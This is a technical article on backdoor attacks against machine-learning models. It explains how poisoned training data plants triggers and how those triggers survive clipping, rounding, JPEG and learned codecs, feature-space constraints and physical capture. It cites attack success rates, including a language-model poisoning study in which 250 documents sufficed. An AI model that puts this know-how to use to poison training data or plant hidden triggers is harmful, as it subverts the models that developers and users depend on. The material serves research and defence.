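# Keeping backdoor triggers within valid inputs: images, audio, text and network traffic

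## What a backdoor trigger is and what makes an input valid

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the backdoor trigger, in which case it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Attackers usually plant the rule by poisoning the training data, which means altering some of the examples the model learns from or adding new ones.

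The first backdoor attacks on modern neural networks date from 2017 and used images. Later work extended them to text, audio, source code and malware detection. The altered input must always remain valid. An image file has to open, a program has to compile, and a network packet that breaks its protocol's rules may never reach the model. These limits leave the attacker much more room to alter some kinds of input than others.

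### One bright pixel

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied pictures from a standard training set of small greyscale digits, made one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy bright, and gave the copies false labels, such as 5 for a picture of a 1. They then added the copies to the training set and trained an ordinary network on everything. Across all 90 ways of pairing a true digit with a false one, the error on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the pixel was bright, the network gave the false label at least 99.9% of the time.

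During training, the network adjusts itself to reproduce the labels. In the altered copies, the digit's shape doesn't match the label but the pixel does, so the network comes to rely on the pixel, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains. Tests on clean pictures reveal nothing wrong, because Gu and colleagues placed the trigger in a corner that was dark in every original image, so no clean picture contains it.

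To measure such an attack, write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input with true label $y$, $y_t$ for the target class (the output that the attacker wants) and $T(x)$ for the input with the trigger in it. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, $\Pr[f(x)=y]$. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

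$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr[f(T(x))=y_t \mid y\neq y_t].$$

The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits the condition $y\neq y_t$ and defines ASR over all test inputs, including those that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfect clean model that ignores the trigger would score 10% under this definition and zero under the conditional formula. The difference hardly matters for an attack that succeeds 99% of the time, but it matters a lot when someone claims that a weak attack works or that a defence has reduced ASR to a few percent.

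A high ASR also reveals little about how precise the trigger is, because any odd mark in the corner might work. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) therefore measured the success rate with a wrong trigger as well, which should be near zero for a precise backdoor.

Poisoning rates are hard to compare across datasets because an attack's success can depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with the same number of poisoned documents in each model's training text. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger phrase when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with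 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference in rate.

Many papers report only the poisoning rate, not the number of poisoned samples. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification (2025)* reports that the attack success rate on a hate-speech dataset rose from 0 to 0.6 as the poisoning rate increased from 0.5% to 10%, while clean accuracy stayed near 0.90. Because the dataset size was fixed, the number of poisoned texts rose in proportion to the rate, so these results can't separate the effects of the two. It is safest to ask for both the rate and the number.

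### What the attacker controls

The digit attack used false labels, which makes it a *dirty-label* attack. In a *clean-label* attack, the labels stay correct. To make the network answer 5, the attacker alters only pictures that show a 5, so a reviewer who compares each picture with its label finds no contradiction. However, the network can learn to classify these pictures from the digit itself, so it learns less from the trigger. Goldblum and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to distort the target-class images first so that their real content is harder to learn and the network relies on the trigger instead.

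Clean-label attackers also have fewer images to work with. If a dataset has ten classes of equal size, an attacker who alters half of the target class has altered 5% of the dataset, and can never alter more than 10%. Some papers report the share of the target class and others the share of the whole dataset. Clean-label attacks may require little skill, though. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label attack on image classifiers, the attacker fixes the trigger before seeing any training image, with no model of their own and no optimisation, and then stamps it on randomly chosen pictures of the target class. The fraction of that class that the attack needs varies with the dataset.

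Attackers also differ in whether they control the training itself. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer outsources the training to a dishonest contractor, who can change the training settings. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change them for the training to converge. Chen and colleagues studied a *data-only* attack, in which the attacker can only add a few pictures to a face recogniser's training set and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. The attack reached an ASR above 90% with 57 pictures of faces wearing a certain pair of purple sunglasses, among about 600,000 images.

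That is a poisoning rate below 0.01%, which perhaps sounds more alarming than it should. The dataset covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 pictures each, and the training procedure drew equally many pictures of each person in every pass. The poisoned pictures may have made up a tenth or more of the target person's folder.

An attacker who controls training faces fewer limits than one who can only supply data. They can feed poisoned inputs to the network as raw numbers that no image format could store, without a curator seeing them, and can tune the trigger and the model's weights together. Only the input shown to the finished model has to be valid. A data-only attacker has to get every poisoned example through someone else's collection, storage and checks. So a trigger's success when the attacker controls training is weak evidence that a data-only attacker could use it.

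The published labels for this distinction are imprecise. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts 20 attacks into "data poisoning" and "training controllable", and puts BadNets under data poisoning. That label fits the method (stamp the inputs, relabel them and add them to the dataset) but not the original experiment. The split is also coarse. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists six places where a backdoor can get in: the software framework, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning and the deployed model. Only data collection fits the data-only attacker.

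### The valid domain, and projection onto it

Let $V$, the *valid domain*, be the set of inputs that the data format, the processing steps and the task accept. A trigger is usable if $T(x)$ lies in $V$ for the inputs $x$ on which the attacker means to use it. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that combine a neural network with logical rules, includes this requirement in its notation by defining the trigger function as a map from the input space to itself. That is the right form, but its strictness depends on how one defines the input space.

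An attacker may add a pattern to $x$ without regard to $V$ and repair the result afterwards. The standard repair is *projection*, which replaces an illegal input $u$ by the nearest legal one:

$$P_V(u)=\arg\min_{v\in V}\lVert v-u\rVert.$$

How hard this is depends on the shape of $V$.

**A bounded range.** Suppose that every value must lie between $a$ and $b$. The squared distance, $\sum_i (v_i-u_i)^2$, has one term per value, and the attacker can choose each $v_i$ independently, so minimizing each term minimizes the sum. The nearest legal value is $u_i$ itself if it lies in the range, and otherwise the nearer end of the range. Choosing values this way is called clipping, $\min(\max(u_i,a),b)$, and Chen and colleagues use it to keep pixels between 0 and 255. Clipping can weaken the trigger. For example, if the trigger adds 20 to a pixel value of 250, only 5 of the 20 remains after clipping.

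If the values must also be integers, the attacker can still choose each one independently, so they round each value and then clip it. Rounding erases small changes. For example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100. Another formula from Chen and colleagues mixes a pattern $k$ into a picture $x$ as $\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A weighted average of two values in the range stays in the range, so the mixture never needs clipping, but its values usually aren't integers and need rounding.

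A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and turns each token into a vector. An attacker who shifts one of these vectors in a direction that helps the attack usually gets a vector that matches no token. Projection then picks the token whose vector is nearest. If every sequence of tokens is valid, the attacker can still project each position separately, searching the list instead of clipping. But a small shift is projected back to the original token, and a larger one may give a word that does not fit the sentence. If $V$ contains only grammatical sentences, the right token at one position depends on the tokens at the others.

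An input can be invalid even when each field is valid on its own, because some fields depend on others. For example, a sales record might have three fields, each a whole number between 0 and 1,000: units sold in shops, units sold online, and the total. The record (300, 500, 800) is valid. If the attacker's trigger adds 300 to the first field, the record becomes (600, 500, 800). Clipping and rounding don't change this record, because every value is still a whole number in range. But the record is invalid, because the first two fields add up to 1,100, not 800.

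True projection has to satisfy the sum rule. The record is off by 300, and the nearest valid point, (500, 400, 900), spreads the correction evenly across the three fields. This reduces the intended change from 300 to 200 and moves two fields the attacker didn't mean to change by 100 each.

Making the repairs one after the other does not make clipping work either. Suppose a record is (900, 800, 800), where the third value must equal the sum of the first two and cannot exceed 1,000. Correcting the sum gives (600, 500, 1,100), but clipping the total to 1,000 then breaks the sum again. The nearest valid record is (550, 450, 1,000), which can be found only by handling both rules together.

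Clipping each value separately is correct when the legal values for one field never depend on the contents of another. This is true of pixels but not of network traffic records, whose counts, sums and averages depend on one another. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, summarises two studies of attacks on network-security classifiers, both of which found that methods built for continuous inputs such as images produced infeasible examples. The method in one study learned the rules among the fields as logical formulas and projected examples onto the records that obeyed them. However, the nearest legal record may still be one that no real traffic would produce.

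### Four levels of validity

"Valid" can mean several things, and a claimed attack may meet one standard and fail the next.

| Level | What has to hold | An input that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Representable | The format can store the values | A brightness of 130.4 in an image that holds only whole numbers |
| Well-formed | The object obeys its format's rules | The sales record with 600, 500 and a total of 800 |
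| Surviving | The trigger outlasts processing | Unused code added to a program as a trigger, when the pipeline deletes unused code |
| Plausible | The input looks ordinary to whoever sees it | A cartoon cat blended visibly into a photograph of a face |

The third row is based on attacks described by Goldblum and colleagues, in which the trigger for a model of source code is "dead" code, meaning lines that can never run. The program compiles and behaves as before, so the first two levels hold. Whether the third holds depends on the pipeline, meaning everything that stores, compresses or otherwise transforms the object before the model reads it. An attack paper that leaves out the pipeline therefore cannot show whether the third level holds.

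A trigger can be visible and still be plausible. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and their model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Anyone could see the note, but few drivers would find it suspicious.

Papers often establish only the first level of validity. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck (2025)*, for example, defines an image as any array of numbers between 0 and 1. This includes many arrays that an ordinary image file cannot store exactly, and it sets no requirements for compression or appearance. The simplification is reasonable for a study of how training unfolds, but meeting this definition does not show that a trigger would work outside the experiment.

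*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model. The example is a random direction multiplied by a strength $r$, and the required $r$ grows with the number of training examples. The clean data all lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, but the poisoned point doesn't have to. This is a strong result for models that accept arbitrary real numbers, but applying it to models that read pixels or packet lengths would also require showing that a valid input can be that large.

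### Problem space and feature space

When rules tie the parts of an input together, it helps to distinguish the real object from the numbers the model computes from it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the space of real objects the *problem space* and the space of numbers the *feature space*. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$, such as an Android app, into a list of numbers $x=\varphi(z)$. The paper studies evasion, in which the attacker alters an object to fool a trained, unpoisoned model. Most of the framework carries over to backdoors, with changes described below.

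They ask the designer of an attack to state four kinds of constraint:

1. *Available transformations*: what the attacker can do to the object. Someone who disguises malware may be able to add code but not remove any.
2. *Preserved semantics*: what the object must still do afterwards. Disguised malware that no longer runs is useless. Since no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, they define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
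3. *Plausibility*: whether a person who inspects the object would take it for a normal one.
4. *Robustness to preprocessing*: which automatic steps the altered object must come through unchanged.

The last of these constraints is stricter than "surviving" in the table above. Compression changes nearly every image, but a trigger survives it if the model still gives the target class afterwards. The second constraint has no exact counterpart in the four levels. It is the one that restricts attackers in security work, where they usually want the object to do something as well as pass.

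Pierazzi and colleagues used the list to compare ten earlier evasion attacks. Three of them, on images, text and Android apps, had not explicitly considered preprocessing. Three more, on faces, PDF files and Windows programs, had discussed conditions or processing steps that would defeat them. The ten attacks are a small sample, chosen as representative, and include no backdoors, but they suggest that the gap between the first level and the third is common in the field rather than limited to one or two papers.

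Much of the research on attacks works in feature space because an attacker can compute there which change would help. Turning the changed features back into a real object is harder. For example, the malware detector DREBIN records which permissions, web addresses, strings and similar items an Android app contains as a list of zeros and ones. Two apps with quite different code can produce the same list, and some lists match no working app. For images, an attacker can partly work back from the features by calculating how each pixel affects them, but this isn't possible for software.

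Changing one feature of a real object can also change others. To switch on one feature, the attacker might add a particular system call to the app. The call needs parameters and supporting code, which switch on further, unintended features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features*, $\eta$. The attacker aims at $x+\delta$ and gets $x+\delta+\eta$. They compare this to projection. In the sales record, for example, the unwanted shifts of 100 in online sales and in the total are side effects of making the record valid. Simple arithmetic gives that correction in advance, but no formula gives the side effects for an app, so the attacker has to build the modified app and check which features changed.

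Let $\Omega$ stand for the limits on feature changes that follow from the rules for real objects. The first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues states that a real object that fools the model exists only if some change $\delta$ within $\Omega$ makes the model misclassify $x+\delta$. This is because the features of any such object give such a $\delta$. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a $\delta$ that fools the model may not be *realisable*, meaning that no real object has the features $x+\delta$.

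Their second theorem states that a solution in feature space is enough if the attacker can produce every change that $\Omega$ permits by some valid alteration of the object. Images come close to meeting this condition, since each pixel can be set independently, but tables of dependent fields do not meet it. The condition is stricter than necessary, because an attacker needs only one realisable change that works.

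None of this makes attacks on constrained inputs impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues took slices of code from harmless apps and transplanted them into malware, guarded by conditions that are always false, so that the new code never runs. They drew on a collection of about 170,000 apps. Every malware sample that their tools could process ended up evading DREBIN, and also a hardened version of it, mostly in under 100 seconds per app. (They left out the apps on which the transplanting software crashed.)

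The finished apps that evaded the hardened version differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded the ordinary version, even though the attacker had to change more features, which had looked like a gain in security. A *perturbation budget*, the largest change that the attacker allows, can thus mislead when it is measured in features but something else limits the attacker.

### The rules apply twice

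An evasion attacker has to find a change that fools a fixed model. A backdoor attacker can first choose a change that real objects can carry, such as a pair of glasses or a sticker, and then teach the model to respond to it. This avoids much of the trouble with $\varphi$, since the attacker doesn't have to turn a feature vector back into an object. The change must still affect the features, so $\varphi(T(z))$ must differ from $\varphi(z)$. For example, an edit to an app that changes none of the features DREBIN records cannot serve as a trigger for DREBIN, even if the edited app is valid.

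A backdoor has to satisfy the rules for valid inputs both in training and in use. NIST accordingly lists control of both training and testing data among the capabilities that a backdoor poisoning attack requires. The poisoned example must be a valid file, keep its trigger through the training pipeline, and look normal next to its label if anyone checks. Later the attacker must reproduce the trigger in a new input, perhaps by placing it in front of a camera, and get it through the deployed system's processing, which may differ from that used in training.

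The two sets of rules need not be the same, and an attacker can exploit the difference. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues blended sunglasses into the training pictures at a fifth of full strength. Nobody could wear glasses that faint, but they were hard to notice in the data. At the time of use, the trigger was the same glasses at full strength, worn normally. With 57 poisoned pictures, the ASR was again above 90%. The model had generalised from the faint glasses, which only had to pass as part of a picture, to solid ones that only had to pass as glasses on a face.

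A backdoor trigger also has to keep many inputs valid, whereas an evasion attack may need only one valid input. In the sales records, a trigger could add 200 to both shop sales and the total, which keeps the sum correct on every record. This turns (300, 500, 800) into (500, 500, 1,000), which is valid, but it turns (100, 850, 950) into (300, 850, 1,150), which is over the limit. The attacker can weaken the trigger on such records or leave them out of the test. An ASR that leaves them out covers only the records with room for the trigger, so readers also need to know how many had no room.

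## Images: pixel ranges, rounding and compression

Images have simpler rules than sales records because the legal values of one pixel never depend on another pixel. An ordinary colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. An additive trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to an image. After adding it, the attacker clips the result to the legal range and rounds it to whole numbers. Software then encodes the image as a file, decodes the file and normalises the values before a network reads them.

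### From a pattern to a saved file

Suppose a trigger raises one pixel by 10 levels and lowers its neighbour by 10. Two grey pixels at 120 become 130 and 110, a difference of 20. Two bright pixels at 250 become 255 and 240, a difference of 15, because clipping at 255 limits the increase to 5. Two pure white pixels become 255 and 245, a difference of 10, which is half the contrast on grey. A budget of 10 levels is therefore an upper limit on the change, and the actual change on a white background is much smaller.

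Rounding can distort or erase a weak trigger. Researchers usually represent brightness as a fraction between 0 and 1, where one level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A change of 0.0016 is 0.4 of a level and rounds to zero, while a change of 0.6 of a level rounds up to a full level. An optimised trigger with many fractional values is therefore saved as a somewhat different pattern, stronger in some places and absent in others. An attacker who works in whole levels avoids this problem.

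Not every trigger needs both clipping and rounding. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, distinguish additive triggers from replacement triggers, which overwrite part of the image. The bright corner pixel used by Gu and colleagues is a replacement trigger. Its designer can choose a valid whole-number pixel value from the start, so it needs neither step.

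A lossless format such as PNG gives back exactly the whole numbers that went in. JPEG does not, as described below.

The last step, normalisation, rescales the decoded values to suit the network. Software divides each value by 255, subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$n=\frac{x/255-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Normalising with $\mu=0.4914$ and $\sigma=0.247$, common settings for the red values of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes), turns black into $-0.4914/0.247\approx-1.99$ and full brightness into $0.5086/0.247\approx2.06$, so valid red values lie between these limits. Clipping the normalised values to [0, 1] is a mistake, because 0 now stands for level 125 and 1 for level 188. Every red value below 125 would become 125, and every one above 188 would become 188.

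Normalisation also changes the scale of the budget. Ten levels, or 10/255, become 0.159 after normalisation, so adding 10/255 to the normalised values changes the picture by only about 2.5 levels. This makes the trigger four times weaker than reported, while the other mistake ruins the picture. A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the step at which it applies. *Checkerboard* handles this correctly by having the attacker add the trigger and clip in pixel values, before any normalisation.

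### Why clipping leaves the checkerboard intact

The trigger in *Checkerboard* is a grid that alternates between slightly lighter and slightly darker from one pixel to the next. With brightness as a fraction, $\alpha$ for the strength, and $u$ and $v$ for a pixel's row and column, the operator is

$$T_\alpha(x)=\mathrm{clip}(x+\alpha\delta,\,0,\,1),\qquad \delta_{u,v}=(-1)^{u+v},$$

with the same $\delta$ in all three colours.

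The choice of pattern rests on a fact about photographs, which is that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. A pattern stands out if natural pictures rarely vary in that way. The paper measures this by $\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of natural images, a table of how strongly each pair of values varies together. An attacker without data can't estimate $\Sigma$, so the paper assumes that only the links between adjacent pixels matter. The task is then to choose a value $g_i$ between −1 and 1 for each pixel so as to maximise

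$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}w_{ij}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the first sum runs over adjacent pairs and all the weights are positive. No squared difference can exceed 4, and it reaches 4 only when one neighbour is +1 and the other −1. A checkerboard achieves this for every pair at once. The only other pattern that does so is the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped.

This derivation ignores clipping. To include it, let $\psi(s)$ be the average change that remains after clipping when the trigger adds $\alpha s$ to a pixel. Increasing $s$ never lowers the clipped pixel value, so $\psi$ never decreases, and the largest possible difference between neighbours is $\psi(1)-\psi(-1)$, which again comes from placing +1 next to −1. Clipping reduces the contrast, as on the white pixels above, but doesn't change the best pattern.

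The result assumes that clipping has the same average effect at every position and in every colour, and that the smoothness weights don't depend on the pattern. Product photographs on white backgrounds would break the first assumption because the borders would clip far more than the centre, so the exact best pattern for such data depends on the images.

The theory is also only a rough guide to what a network learns. It ranks horizontal and vertical stripes equally on a square image, but in a matched test on CIFAR-10, horizontal stripes reached an attack success rate of 58.44% and vertical stripes reached 84.01%. In the same test, the checkerboard reached 95.72% and random noise of the same maximum strength reached 0.64%.

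The attacker got that 95.72% ASR by altering 20 of the 50,000 training images by at most 10 levels each and using a trigger of the same strength at test time. An unpoisoned network assigned 5.20% of triggered images to the target class, so nearly all of the effect came from the 20 altered images. Clean accuracy did not fall. The attack was weaker on a small vision transformer, a network design that usually needs more data, where 20 images gave an ASR of 35.77%.

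The test trigger doesn't have to match the training trigger. Raising the test trigger from 10 levels to 15 increased the ASR to 99.76%. The gain was much larger when the training trigger was fainter. With 4 levels in training, the ASR was 37.47% for a test trigger of 4 levels and 95.92% for one of 10. Chen and colleagues also used a stronger trigger at test time than in training for their faint sunglasses. A budget given only for the training images therefore doesn't show how visible the attack is in use.

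Clipping also makes the trigger harder to filter out. The paper tests a filter designed for the known checkerboard pattern, which estimates how much of the pattern an image contains and subtracts it. Without clipping, a triggered image and its clean version would be identical after filtering, and the attack would fail completely. With clipping, the ASR was still 50.04%, and 89.19% with a test trigger of double strength.

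The likely reason is that the filter subtracts the checkerboard at the same strength everywhere. In a mostly grey picture, it estimates a strength of about 10 and uses that in the white areas too, where the trigger had left pixel values of 255 and 245. These become 245 and 255, so the checkerboard remains, with light and dark swapped.

### What JPEG does to a fine pattern

JPEG cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to rapidly alternating. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number and rounds the result. The divisors are generally larger for fine patterns, where people are less likely to notice errors. With a divisor of 10, for example, a strength of 30 is stored as 3 and comes back as 30. With a divisor of 80, the result is 0.375, which rounds to zero, and the pattern is lost. This is the same problem as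 rounding pixel values, but with much coarser steps. Lower quality settings use larger divisors.

A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide alternates as fast as an image can, so it is badly placed to survive. *Checkerboard* also tests a coarser version with squares two pixels wide. The ASRs on CIFAR-10 after compression were:

| JPEG quality | One-pixel squares, test trigger of 10 levels | One-pixel squares, 20 levels | Two-pixel squares, 10 levels | Two-pixel squares, 20 levels |
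|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85% | 0.95% | 3.10% | 52.67% |
| 75 | 0.80% | 0.78% | 23.87% | 94.64% |
| 85 | 0.64% | 0.64% | 47.54% | 98.44% |
| 95 | 44.77% | 89.17% | 52.81% | 98.01% |

An attack that works almost perfectly on uncompressed images fails completely when they are compressed at quality 85, and doubling the trigger's strength at test time doesn't help. At quality 95, the attack keeps most of its effectiveness.

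The coarser two-pixel pattern does much better, but the comparison is uneven because the attacker altered 100 images for it and only 20 for the default. With 20 images and no compression, it reached only 33.93%, so some of its success in the table comes from the extra poisoned images. The paper also doesn't say whether the training images were JPEG-compressed. The table may therefore measure whether a network can learn the trigger from compressed images, or only whether a trigger learned from uncompressed images still works on compressed ones.

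The clean accuracy a defender loses to compression depends on image size. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, compression at quality 85 reduced clean accuracy by about two percentage points. On 100 ImageNet classes, with images 224 pixels wide, the loss was less than half a point, and the default trigger's ASR fell from 83.76% to 0.16%. However, the two-pixel version, with 650 altered images, still reached 85.67% on these classes at its highest test strength.

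### Three invisible triggers after compression

The checkerboard is easily damaged, but other triggers change the image in different ways. FTrojan splits the image into blocks, alters selected frequencies and transforms it back, which spreads small changes over all the pixels. BppAttack uses a reduced number of colour levels as its trigger. This rounds pixel values more coarsely than the format requires, so the output is already valid. WaNet warps the image slightly. The new pixels are averages of old ones, so they stay in range and need only rounding.

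All three reach high ASRs on uncompressed images. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, asked what happens when compression comes between the attacker and the training. In their setting the attacker releases a poisoned dataset, and a codec (a program that compresses and decompresses images) processes every picture, clean or poisoned, before the victim trains on it. They used traffic signs, faces and CIFAR-10, with older codecs such as JPEG, JPEG 2000 and BPG and with newer ones based on neural networks. These are their results for CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, a common image classifier:

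| Trigger | Change to the picture | Poisoning rate | ASR after a learned codec (Mbt-2018) | ASR after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Alters selected frequencies | 5% | 12.53% | 10.82% |
| BppAttack | Reduces the number of colour levels | 20% | 44.17% | 43.92% |
| WaNet | Bends the picture | 10% | 77.58% | 73.29% |

The two codecs work differently but do nearly the same damage. Li, Chen and Chen attribute the damage to the loss of fine detail, and in a separate test they found that removing the high frequencies from triggered images also lowered the ASR sharply. WaNet may hold up best because it bends the picture, which moves whole outlines as well as fine texture. The ranking doesn't depend only on the triggers, though. The poisoning rates differ, and on MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, WaNet's ASR after the learned codec was only 16.74%.

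FTrojan's figure may mean that the trigger no longer has any effect. The tables give no ASR for an unpoisoned network, and if the ASR counts pictures that already belong to the target class, a trigger with no effect would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The same doubt applies to the faces, where FTrojan scored 31.16% on ResNet18. In *Checkerboard*'s eight-class version of that face dataset, the target class holds 28% of the training images, so a similar share here would account for most of the score.

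Compression may not be the only thing that weakens the other two attacks, WaNet and BppAttack. Dunnett and colleagues list both among the attacks that assume the attacker controls training, but in this test the attacker controls only the data. Still, the ASRs fell further as compression grew stronger, which suggests that compression is the main cause.

Some attacks use traces of compression as the trigger, and one might expect these to be safe. They aren't, because they rely on the clean pictures having no such traces. When all the pictures went through the same codec, two attacks of this kind scored 23.20% and 27.10% on CIFAR-10. (One of them normally tunes the compression and the classifier together, so this was not its home ground.)

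Triggers designed for compression regain a high attack success rate (ASR). Li, Chen and Chen's own attack makes the encoder keep more detail in some parts of a poisoned image than in others. With a single target class, its ASR exceeded 97% for every codec they tried.

Knowing the codec helps the attacker a great deal. The same paper added a simulated codec to the trigger optimisation in Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On traffic signs, this raised the ASR from 23.54% to 67.53% when the victim used that codec, but the ASR was 11.07% when the victim used a different one. An attacker who uploads pictures to a site that recompresses them may not know which codec and quality the site uses. The paper's compression-adapted attack was more robust to a second, unplanned compression. After JPEG at quality 75, it kept an ASR of 88.87% or 95.65%, depending on the pattern. At quality 50, the ASR fell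 to between 73% and 80%, but clean accuracy also fell by up to nine points.

Robustness to JPEG isn't new. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reported that JPEG compression at any quality above 30 barely lowered its ASR on CIFAR-10. But as Li, Chen and Chen point out, such methods typically need the attacker to take part in the victim's training, so they are not data-only attacks.

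Frequency triggers have also been applied to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *FreqDoor* (2026) blends selected frequencies of a second image into a clean one, with a setting that balances the trigger's strength against its visibility. The blended spectrum must then be converted back to pixels, which need to be clipped, rounded and usually compressed like those of any other image.

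### When the trigger is a real object

A physical trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses worn in front of a camera, avoids most of this arithmetic because the camera always produces a valid image. The attacker doesn't have to clip pixel values or stay within a pixel budget. However, the attacker loses control over how the trigger looks, because its pixels now depend on distance, angle, light and anything blocking the view.

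The definition of ASR has to change accordingly. Let $z$ be a scene, $T(z)$ the scene with the object in it, and $c_\theta$ the camera under conditions $\theta$. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{physical}}=\Pr_{z,\theta}\big[f(c_\theta(T(z)))=y_t \mid y\neq y_t\big].$$

The measured success rate depends on which conditions the testers include. A trigger may succeed 100% of the time when photographed indoors from two metres, but that result is very little evidence of how well it would work on a street at dusk.

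Small digital triggers are fragile under even mild changes. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a black and grey trigger of 3 by 3 pixels in a fixed place. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels at test time cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also lowered the ASR, while brightening them had little effect. Mirroring the whole image before classification cut the ASR to 1.1%, but did not affect another attack that used a symmetric trigger.

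To fix this, they randomly mirrored, shrank and padded the poisoned pictures during training. The square then worked 100% of the time under every transformation they tested. They also printed some of the triggered pictures and photographed them from near and far. The network trained with these variations gave the target class for every photograph, while the ordinary one failed. They tried only a few pictures, so the result shows that the trigger can survive printing and photographing but is weak evidence of how often it does.

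The best evidence on everyday objects as triggers comes from face recognition. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects: stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. For each object, they added the photographs showing it to the training data under a false name. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects reached attack success rates of at least 98% on one common network. Earrings reached 69% and also lowered clean accuracy.

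Earrings work poorly as a trigger because face recognisers rely most on the middle of the face, and an object at the edge has little influence on the result. Position therefore partly determines how well a physical trigger works, as brightness does for a digital one. The paper's summary gives an attack success rate above 90% for every object except the earrings, but its results include 81% for white tape on another network. The attacks also required poisoning 15 to 25% of the training data, a share few outsiders could supply.

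Chen and colleagues had found earlier that real reading glasses made a harder trigger than sunglasses. Their attack tolerated different camera angles.

An attacker can also leave the object out of the training data. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) altered correctly labelled pictures of the target person by at most 16 levels, choosing the changes so that the network would learn features of another person in sunglasses. No sunglasses were visible in the altered pictures. With a tenth of the target person's pictures altered, the strongest version of the attack succeeded in 97.8 to 100% of cases across five pairs of people. The method worked much less well on animals, where the network mistook cats photographed with a tennis ball for the target species in only 10 to 36% of cases. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses hide the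 eyes, which the network needs to recognise a face, whereas a ball leaves the cat visible.

Unlike pixel patterns, real objects used as triggers can set off a backdoor by accident, because other people own them too. In the same study, the attack was meant to work for only one person, but the model also assigned up to 13.9% of photographs of other people with the trigger object to the target class. When the trigger was a fake beard, lookalike objects also set off the backdoor in about half the cases. Adding a term to the attacker's optimisation reduced accidental activation by other people but had almost no effect on activation by lookalike objects. Such accidents could expose a backdoor before anyone uses it.

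Object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a scene, add more variation because a trigger may appear anywhere and at any size. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as its trigger and trains with it at many sizes, positions and fields of view. A mug is an easy trigger to make plausible because it looks ordinary in most rooms. *CIS-BA* (2025) bases its trigger on how objects interact in space instead of on a printed pattern. It reports ASRs near 100% in four test videos and about 5% lower in two videos with extreme angles and long distances. Six videos are weak evidence for a claim about the real world, but the paper does grade its conditions by difficulty.

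*BadCLIP++* (2026) gives a good example of how to test a printed trigger. It printed the trigger as stickers and put them on fruit, dishes and food packages. It then bent, turned and partly covered the stickers and photographed them with two phones, without editing the photos or retraining the model.

A physical object can produce a valid camera image and still be an impractical trigger. A sticker on a road sign affects every passing car until someone removes it, as *FIGhost* (2025) notes, and a laser dot is visible and traceable to its source. *FIGhost* proposes fluorescent ink for traffic signs instead.

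### Invisible to people, visible to a detector

Many attack papers call an attack stealthy because a clean image and a triggered one look the same side by side. This comparison shows that the triggered image is plausible to a human viewer, but not that a program can't tell the two apart. A simple program can do so for several of the triggers above.

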